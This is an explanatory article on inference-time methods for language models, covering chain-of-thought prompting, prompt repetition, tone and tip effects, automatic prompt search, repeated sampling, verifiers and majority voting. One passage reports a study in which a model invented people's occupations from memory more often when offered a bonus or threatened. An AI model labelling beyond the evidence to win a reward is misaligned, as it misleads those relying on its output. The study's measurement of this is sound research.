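# Quick capability gains from inference-time methods: prompting, repeated sampling, search and verification

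## What inference-time methods are and where extra compute can go

Inference-time methods improve a language model's output while people are using it, without training it again. A user can reword the request, let the model work for longer, or run the same request twenty times and keep the best result. "Inference" means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce an answer. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model takes in and puts out. They also call these methods "test-time scaling" or "inference scaling". Since about 2020, the methods have grown from a few prompting tricks into agent runs that use millions of tokens on one task.

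### How a model produces text

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and using the model afterwards doesn't change them. The model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models, so a page of 3,000 characters is about 860 tokens.

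Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* divides generation into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once. Then it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each new token requires one full pass through the model, according to Columbia University's lecture notes *Lec 10*, and the loop ends at a special end-of-text token or a length limit. A 2,000-token answer therefore takes about 2,000 passes, which makes the number of tokens a decent measure of compute, although a pass through a bigger model uses more.

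The software can always take the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Greedy decoding may not produce the most probable answer as a whole, and finding that answer would mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the answer's length.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z_i*, then at temperature *T* its probability is

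p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives an example with five candidate tokens whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling, which gives roughly 0.73, 0.18, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.003. Raising it to 2 takes square roots instead, and the leading token drops to about 0.35. Temperature changes how often the weaker candidates are sampled, but it adds no knowledge, because the order of the candidates and the model's weights stay the same.

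Because the model samples each token at random, the same prompt can give a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer. Suppose that at the first step of a word problem the model gives a probability of 0.75 to "multiply", which is correct, and 0.25 to "add". About one run in four then starts by adding, and most of what follows builds on that mistake.

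In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, typically answered only 50–80% of the questions consistently, even at low temperatures. Models with 50 to 80 billion weights seemed much more consistent. Anthropic warns its customers that even a temperature of 0, which most services treat as a request for greedy decoding, doesn't guarantee identical output. Lecture notes from Columbia University attribute this to rounding, because large services store numbers with very few bits and tiny differences between hardware routines can compound as the computation goes on.

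Users of the newest models mostly can't change the temperature any more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and they can't switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to reject requests that contain it. Anthropic removed it from its Python toolkit in August 2026, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. OpenAI and Google instead offer a choice of effort or thinking level, from "minimal" or "low" up to "max" on some models, so the main setting now controls how much compute goes into an answer.

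### Cheap to build, sometimes dear to run

These methods are appealing because many of the gains are easy to get. They require no retraining, a programmer can often build one in days, and the same method tends to work on many models and many kinds of task. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, describes raising a base model's accuracy from about 15% to about 52% with such methods while writing a book chapter on them. A base model has had no training in answering questions carefully, so it had a lot of room to improve, and one shouldn't expect the same gain from a finished product.

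Researchers measure such gains on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A program can score the answers, for example by running a model's code against tests, or a second model can grade them. Benchmarks let researchers compare methods, but the results may not carry over to other tasks.

That makes it hard to say which of two methods helps more if one raises a mathematics score and the other a coding score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the ratio *C′/C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C′* is the estimated training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the method. A gain of 5 means that the method improved the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would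 have.

They also kept apart two costs that are easy to run together, the one-time cost of building a method and the extra cost of running it on every query. These are some of their estimates:

| Method | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost per query, as a multiple of the plain model | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | 0 | between 5 and 50 | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others |
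| Chain of thought (reasoning in writing before the answer) | 0 | 10 | over 9 on many benchmarks |
| Tree of thoughts (a search through partial lines of reasoning) | 0 | 100 | too little data |
| A scoring model that picks the best of 100 answers | about 0.05% | 200 | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark |

The numbers are out of date because they describe models from 2023. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers without running experiments, so they had little confidence in any single number. But the gap between the two compute columns still holds. Three of the four methods used no training compute, and every one of them made each answer take several times more compute, up to 200 times.

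Whether the cost of repeated attempts matters depends on how many answers someone needs. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Excluding the prompt, a 1,000-token answer costs 4 cents and a hundred attempts cost $4. That is negligible for a mathematician trying to prove one difficult lemma, but a service that answers a million questions a day would see its daily bill rise from $40,000 to $4 million.

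Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with roughly a tenth of the compute needed about ten times as many inference tokens to reach the same score. This substitution works only within a certain range of budgets, beyond which extra tokens do little for a model that is too weak.

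### Where the extra effort can go

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. Adding solved examples, or a line asking the model to reason step by step, uses more compute because it makes the input longer and usually the output as well.

Extra compute can also let a single attempt run longer, up to a limit set by a token budget. Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use any intermediate result the model has written down. Reasoning models produce these longer attempts by default. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, some signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In agent work, where a program gives the model tools such as a command line, a long attempt also includes running code, reading the error and trying a fix.

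Extra compute can also go into several independent attempts at the same request. Because no attempt uses another's results, they can all run at once, and the user waits hardly longer than for one. But it also means that twenty attempts may all make the same discovery or the same mistake.

Attempts that build on earlier ones avoid some of that waste. A model can use an error message to revise its last answer, or a program can keep and extend only the promising partial solutions. But each round has to wait for the one before it, and later attempts can inherit bad ideas as well as good ones. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides the field similarly, into parallel sampling, tree search, multi-turn correction and long chains of thought, and notes that the four overlap and that people combine them.

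The best use of a given budget seems to depend on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one deep run with several shallower ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget helped most on plain question-answering and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a code repository. This is roughly what one would expect, since each new attempt has to explore the repository again. The model matters too. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems, generating over thirty billion tokens, and found that no single strategy was best everywhere.

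### Producing a right answer and recognising it

Independent attempts have the simplest mathematics. Say that a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt (p = 0.05) and makes 20 attempts (k = 20), the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore about 64%. With 100 attempts, it rises to 99.4%.

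Each additional attempt adds less than the one before. The first adds 5 percentage points and the twenty-first adds less than 2, because it helps only if the first twenty have all failed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same formula to show that, on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help, and if it is one in a million, an even chance of success takes about 700,000 attempts.

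The *p* in the formula is the chance of solving one particular problem in a single attempt, so a benchmark average is not a valid substitute. A model could score 5% on a benchmark by solving half the problems one time in ten and the other half never. Twenty attempts per problem would then solve about 44% of the problems, rather than the 64% the formula gives for *p* = 5%, and no number of attempts would solve more than 50%.

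Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. A correct attempt is useful only if someone can tell that it is right. In the example, twenty attempts contain one correct answer on average, so a user who picks one at random is right 5% of the time. The whole improvement from 5% to 64% depends on selection, the choice of which answer to return. A majority vote, which returns the most common answer, helps little here because a single correct answer loses to any wrong answer that appears twice.

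The user needs a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects an attempt. This could be a program that checks every step of a formal proof, a suite of software tests, or another model that judges the answer. Verifiers make mistakes, and these matter more when correct attempts are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt but also accepts one in ten wrong ones. If only one of twenty attempts is correct, the verifier will accept it along with about two of the nineteen wrong ones, so most of the accepted answers will still be wrong. Xia and colleagues point out that most tasks have no perfect verifier, so rising coverage often doesn't give the user better answers.

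Experiments by McFadyen and colleagues give an idea of how much it helps to recognize a correct answer. They let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many fields. Resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when a truthful message told the model whether each submission was correct, and by 9.3 points without that message. Researchers call this signal oracle feedback, and almost nobody has it outside a test. Even the 9.3-point figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When the team instead scored runs without feedback by their first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models would reach a good answer and then revise it into a worse one.

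*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. It may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable, as in much ordinary work. The developers of the leading models have already built long reasoning into their products, so a user who tells GPT-6 Astra to think before answering is requesting something it already does. How much quick improvement can methods applied from outside the model still add, on which tasks, and at what price per answer?

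## Prompts that make a model reason in writing, from 2020

In 2020, improving a prompt mostly meant putting solved examples before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called this few-shot prompting, and used "one-shot" for a single example and "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples. A few-shot prompt typically held 10 to 100 examples, as many as the model could take in at once. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

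### Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

Examples that gave only a question and its answer did little for problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written reasoning, which they called a chain of thought, between each question and its answer. The model then imitated the examples by writing out its own reasoning before answering the new question. Eight such examples, written by hand, were enough for most of their arithmetic benchmarks.

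One illustration is a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The gains on benchmarks were large. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, according to the comparison in Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Kojima and colleagues also found that the examples weren't essential. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed its reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a clean final answer. These are their scores for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time,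 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems with several steps:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with written reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On GSM8K, adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy by 30 points, compared with 5 points for eight plain examples. The exact wording mattered less than whether it got the model to start working through the problem. Of the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" did best, but the single word "First," reached 77.3%. "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing.

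Examples seem to teach a model the form of an answer more than the task. Worked examples from a multiple-choice commonsense quiz raised the model's score on multiple-choice algebra from 22.4% to 31.9%. On MultiArith, where the answers are plain numbers, the same examples raised the score only from 17.7% to 27.0%, while worked arithmetic examples raised it to 88.2%.

### Why the written steps help

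A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, *L*, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A model that answers at once therefore has only *L* steps to reach the answer. In the apple problem, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass. If it writes "3" first, later passes can use that number from the text, and only the addition is left. An answer that follows *n* tokens of working can therefore depend on a chain of roughly *n × L* steps.

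Wei and colleagues tested other explanations. To check whether the extra tokens help only because the model runs for longer, they had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before answering. The dots added passes but recorded no intermediate results, and the score stayed about where it was without any reasoning. To check whether the worked examples only remind the model of relevant knowledge, they had models write the reasoning after the answer, which didn't help either. Writing just the equation helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is most of the difficulty.

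The steps help only if they are correct. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of reasoning that had led one model to a correct answer and found 48 sound throughout. Of 50 that had led to a wrong answer, 23 had only a small error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the other 27 contained a misunderstanding or became incoherent.

In 2022, models with far fewer than 100 billion weights wrote fluent nonsense and often scored lower than they did without written steps. Written steps also helped little or not at all on single-step problems. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, the "step by step" sentence lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. The limit on size has since disappeared, as results below for some much smaller models show, but it still makes sense that written steps help most on problems that have several steps.

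### What the same prompts add now

In 2022, models usually answered straight away unless the prompt stopped them. Later models learned from large amounts of worked reasoning, and most now write out steps for a mathematics problem without being told to. By 2024, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompts was already hard to detect in some tests. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) pooled the results of several models and found that these prompts added at most 2.78 percentage points on any benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

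Chain-of-thought prompts help reasoning models even less. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) summarizes a 2025 test by Meincke and colleagues as finding that explicit chain-of-thought prompts gave these models minimal benefit and that short, direct prompts may suit them better.

Salah and Muneer's own small experiment also supports this. They gave 39 olympiad-level problems to Grok-4.1, a model whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off, using either a plain prompt or one that told it to solve the problem step by step. They tested four temperatures, with one run per setting. The number of problems solved never differed by more than three between the prompts at any temperature, although they present the results as evidence that the best prompt depends on the temperature. With reasoning on, the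 model succeeded in 87 of 156 attempts across the four temperatures with the plain prompt and 85 of 156 with the step-by-step prompt. Switching the reasoning mode on made far more difference, raising the share of correct answers across both prompts from 7% to 55%.

Few-shot examples can now do harm. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared prompts on GSM8K with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Mathstral's developer had trained it specifically on multi-step mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with some strength in reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without that emphasis. The last column gives the best result from any number of worked examples taken from the benchmark's own training set:

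| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points but raised Llama's by 13. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to distraction, since a model that already reasons well has to copy someone else's style and format while it solves the problem. One of their controls supports this explanation. When the examples were solutions that Mathstral itself had written, its score stayed between 81.6% and 83.6%, close to its score without examples.

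Some of the apparent harm comes only from the answer's format. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the benchmark's own notation, and 86.9% when the team asked the model to restate its final number. All three models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model in the current sense, so the exact losses won't carry over to a model like GPT-6 Astra. But developers still commonly report scores obtained with worked examples, which makes a model like Mathstral look weaker than it is and any new method compared with that score look better.

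### A gain depends on its baseline

The gain from a method is the difference between the score with it and the score without it, the baseline, so it depends equally on both. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported that a plain prompt scored 12.7% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. "Let's think step by step" scored 54.8% and 52.3% in the same two settings. Changing how the final answer was requested, which had nothing to do with reasoning, therefore turned a 42-point gain into a 2-point loss.

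To measure what written reasoning adds, researchers need the model's score without it, which they usually get by asking for the answer alone. But the model may reason in writing anyway, and then its baseline already includes part of the effect. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this.

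They compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. Each model also answered the same questions after "Let's think step by step". They tested 36 models: 29 open ones with up to 35 billion weights, six larger ones with up to 675 billion, and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). They ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, 14 to 18 of them distinct, so that no single phrasing could decide the result.

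Many models ignored the instruction. The 29 smaller ones wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of their requested answers on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and in 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. One Qwen model, told to give only the result of a division, began with the rule for dividing by a fraction and wrote 84 tokens. Some long answers only restated the question, but a language model acting as judge found a real reasoning step in about two thirds of the long answers on mathematics and in at most 1% of the short ones. The judge agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. On MATH-500 the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers after "step by step".

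Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, and it reasoned without being asked more than most. Over 398 MATH-500 questions, 79% of its requested answers were long. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it gained 2.7 points over those requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers. The two gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points, respectively, on a smaller set of BIG-Bench Hard questions, and 1.4 and 6.1 points on GSM8K.

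A short calculation shows where most of the gap comes from. Call the model's accuracy with chain of thought *C*, its accuracy with forced answers *F*, and the share of its requested answers that are long *w*. Suppose that long requested answers are as good as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as good as forced answers. The accuracy of requested answers is then

R = w·C + (1 − w)·F

and the gain measured against them is

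C − R = (1 − w)·(C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, *w* is 0.79 and *C − F* is 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of about 3.4 points, not far from the 2.7 the team observed. The measured gain shrinks as a model reasons unasked more often, and at *w* = 1 it would be zero even if the model couldn't solve any problem without writing out its reasoning.

A small gain can therefore have two causes. The task may not need written reasoning, which seems to be the case for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where the typical model gained only 0.7 points. Or the model may already be reasoning without being told to. For Qwen4-Max, adding "think step by step" to a prompt should gain about 2.7 points, while the 16.0 figure shows how much the model depends on writing things down.

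The choice of baseline also affects which models appear to benefit more. In about one in five pairs of models, switching the baseline from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more from chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues also tested the claim that chain of thought helps larger models more, using eight model series with several sizes each. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series with requested answers and four with forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six with requested answers and all eight with forced answers.

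Few-shot prompting with five examples that gave only bare answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points when the team measured with requested answers, but raised it by 2.87 points with forced answers. The examples had cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. It seems that they help a little with the task itself, but when a model is free to write, they also lead it to stop reasoning, which lowers accuracy by more than the examples raise it. This did not happen with Mathstral, whose examples included the working.

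Even when told more strictly not to show any working "under any circumstances", the 29 models gave long answers a third of the time. Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short is more reliable, but it can change how the model answers in other ways. Ariel and colleagues recommend that researchers state how they obtained the direct answer and how often the models gave long answers anyway. The correction by *w* also failed on HotpotQA, where many correct answers are long names and length is a poor indicator of reasoning. The comparison is getting harder to make for the newest models, because the flagships of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

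### Repeating the prompt

One prompting trick that works without asking for reasoning is to send the whole prompt twice. When a language model processes a token, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones. If a list of answer options comes before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy.

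Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt in early 2025 on seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with instructions not to reason. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly worse in none. Their lenient threshold would produce about seven false positives in 70 tests, but these would include both better and worse results, so luck can't explain 47 to 0. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. They were largest on a task built to show the effect, giving the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help.

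The trick doubles the input, but the model processes input tokens in parallel, and its answers don't get longer. Response times didn't increase either, except with very long prompts on Anthropic's models.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt lost most of its advantage. Repetition won 5 of 28 tests, lost 1 and made no clear difference in 22. They expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which has much the same effect as a second copy. They also observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request. This suggests that repetition would help today's flagship models little, although none of the seven models tested was that recent. It is probably still useful for people who run a cheap model without reasoning to save money.

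In an earlier study, *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models on reading-comprehension and fact questions, repeating only the question, three or five times. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points in single cases, but no difference was statistically significant. Their usual prompt put the passage before the question, so the model could already use the whole passage when processing the question, and another copy of the question added little.

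That doesn't explain everything, because they also put the question both before and after the passage, so the model could read the passage with the question in mind, and this didn't help either. In their tests without a passage, where repeating the question repeats nearly the whole prompt, the larger models' scores hardly changed. Repetition probably helps when the model has to locate something in the prompt or match its parts to one another, and helps much less when it has to recall a fact or find a sentence that is easy to spot.

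### Politeness, tips and threats

Advice about tone has mostly come from small experiments. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. There were only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two of them. When the researchers reran the questions in February 2026, very rude prompts scored 82.6% and very polite ones 82.2%.

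The new run was part of a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone*, in which Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put 570 exam questions from 57 subjects to four models in seven tones, from flattery to death threats. Tone did affect scores, but the effect differed by model. Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 89.4% to 90.7% and lowered GPT-5-nano's from 82.4% to 71.2%. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by about 10 points, and no tone beat a neutral one on GPT-4o. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and the rude prompts scored lower in 27 of 36 comparisons. A neutral prompt looks like the safe choice, because in the larger study the best tone gained only about 2 points over it and the worst lost 11.

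The idea of offering a tip came from a social media post, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested it by promising GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 between $1 and $1,000. More recent models don't seem to respond to money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight kinds of small tasks, such as adding numbers, solving a sudoku or copying distorted text. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no payment. The difference isn't significant, with 3,680 answers in each condition. Individual models' scores rose on some tasks and fell on others, with no pattern.

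Incentives can still change whether a model answers or abstains. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three recent models to label short texts about people, using only what the text stated. Some texts included a celebrity's name and a remark about hobbies but no occupation, so the right label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation from memory in 17.0% of these cases. The rate rose to 25.7% with a warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place in the project, and to 29.3% with a bonus for every specific label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never made the mistake under any instruction.

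The bonus openly rewarded the wrong behaviour, whereas the warning was meant to make the model more careful but made the labels worse. Giving the model useful information worked. One sentence explaining that the person might merely have the same name as someone famous reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's rate to zero.

### Letting a program search for the prompt

The effect of a phrase differs so much from one model to the next that it makes sense to test many prompts and keep the best. Programs can automate this. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model reads what went wrong and then rewrites the prompt.

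The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way of scoring the results. The program runs the prompt on a handful of tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages or the requirements an answer failed to meet. A language model reads all this and proposes a new version of the prompt. If the new version does better on the same handful of tasks, the program scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. The program then picks a candidate from the pool to improve next and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

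The search can pick any prompt that has the top score on at least one task, even if its average isn't the best, unless another candidate makes it redundant. This lets a prompt with an unusual strategy survive. On four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt. Always improving the current best prompt gained 6.1, because the search kept getting stuck on one idea.

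The resulting prompts read like instructions to a new colleague. In one task, a model had to read a summary of the first search results and then write a second query. The starting prompt named the inputs and the output in one line. The final version was about a page long, with examples and instructions to look for what the first search had missed and not to paraphrase the original question.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2% and that of Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. GPT-4.1 Mini, used in a system that searches for documents, went from 38% to 69% on HotpotQA, but it improved only from 47.8% to 52.7% on a test of following instructions. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat reinforcement learning, which gained 3.7 points on average, although reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also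 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points, so at least some of their content is advice about the task rather than a quirk of one model.

These gains are much bigger than anything from tone or tips, but they are measured against very short starting prompts. A careful page of instructions from someone who knew the task would have left less to gain. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

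For Qwen3 8B, the search used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per benchmark, including scoring, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the search's runs went into checking candidates on the validation set. The search only has to be done once. At the average of 3,936 runs, it adds about 0.4% to the runs needed to answer a million questions, but if the prompt is used for only a hundred questions, the search takes nearly forty times as many runs as answering them. The longer prompt also adds some input tokens to every query.

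The harder requirement is scoring, because GEPA needs tasks for which somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. It also learns more when the feedback explains the failure. This is easy to arrange for code or mathematics with known answers, but for a task such as drafting advice to a client, a person may have to grade the examples and explain the grades in writing.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find a prompt that lowers the score while keeping the task solvable. One such prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a set of competition problems from 76% to 10%. The prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the instruction on how to format the answer. Most of the lost points came from responses that ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

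## Many attempts and a vote, from 2021

Even with a good prompt, a single answer depends on random draws. A program can reduce that dependence by sampling many attempts and choosing one, but it has to choose without access to the right answer. In 2021 and 2022, three teams found different ways to make that choice.

### Scoring, filtering and counting

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a second model to estimate the probability that each attempt was right. They called it a verifier, but "scoring model" or "scorer" describes it better because it doesn't accept or reject attempts. They hired people to write the GSM8K word problems for this work.

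The researchers first trained a GPT-3 model briefly on about 7,500 solved problems. The model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. Another GPT-3 model, the scorer, learned from these marks to predict whether a solution was right. For a new problem, the system samples 100 solutions and returns the one the scorer rates highest.

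With a scorer, a model with 6 billion weights did slightly better than a model with 175 billion weights that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger. They also stopped training the model that wrote the solutions early, because longer training improved its single answers but made its attempts more alike, so fewer problems had a right solution among the 100 attempts.

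DeepMind's AlphaCode took sampling much further. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built it for programming contests, where a program has to pass hidden tests and wrong submissions cost points. They allowed it ten submissions per problem. It chose them in three steps:

1. The model writes up to a million programs for one problem, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts include randomly chosen topic tags and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.
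2. A filter runs every program on the few example tests printed in the problem statement and discards those that fail, about 99% of them. Thousands can remain.
3. A separate model invents further test inputs. Nobody knows the right outputs for these, but programs that give the same outputs on all of them probably do the same thing, so they go into one cluster. AlphaCode submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest.

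AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million samples per problem, and in ten simulated contests it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Without clustering, going from 100,000 samples to a million raised the share of solved problems from 28.2% to 31.8%. Using clustering to select from 100,000 samples also raised it to 31.8%, so on this test better selection helped as much as drawing ten times as many samples.

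Starting with the largest cluster worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways.

Self-consistency uses the same idea without tests or a second model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a model the usual worked examples, sampled 40 chains of thought at a moderate temperature, ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. In one of their problems, a 60-mile bike trip has a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled attempts reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

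Voting raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was smaller on tasks that need less calculation, such as the everyday-knowledge quiz CommonsenseQA (1.7 points). Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that attempt didn't help. Without an adjustment for the attempt's length, weighting cut PaLM's GSM8K score to 59.9%. With the adjustment, the score was 74.1%, about the same as for the plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities were about equal.

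Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten attempts to limit computation, since that many brought most of the gain in most of their tests. They also found that answers with more votes were right more often, so a split vote is a warning that the model may be wrong. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It can't count votes for essays, because two good essays won't match word for word.

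### When the most common answer is wrong

The right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts, and its errors vary enough that no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. A vote among 100 attempts will then be right more than 99% of the time.

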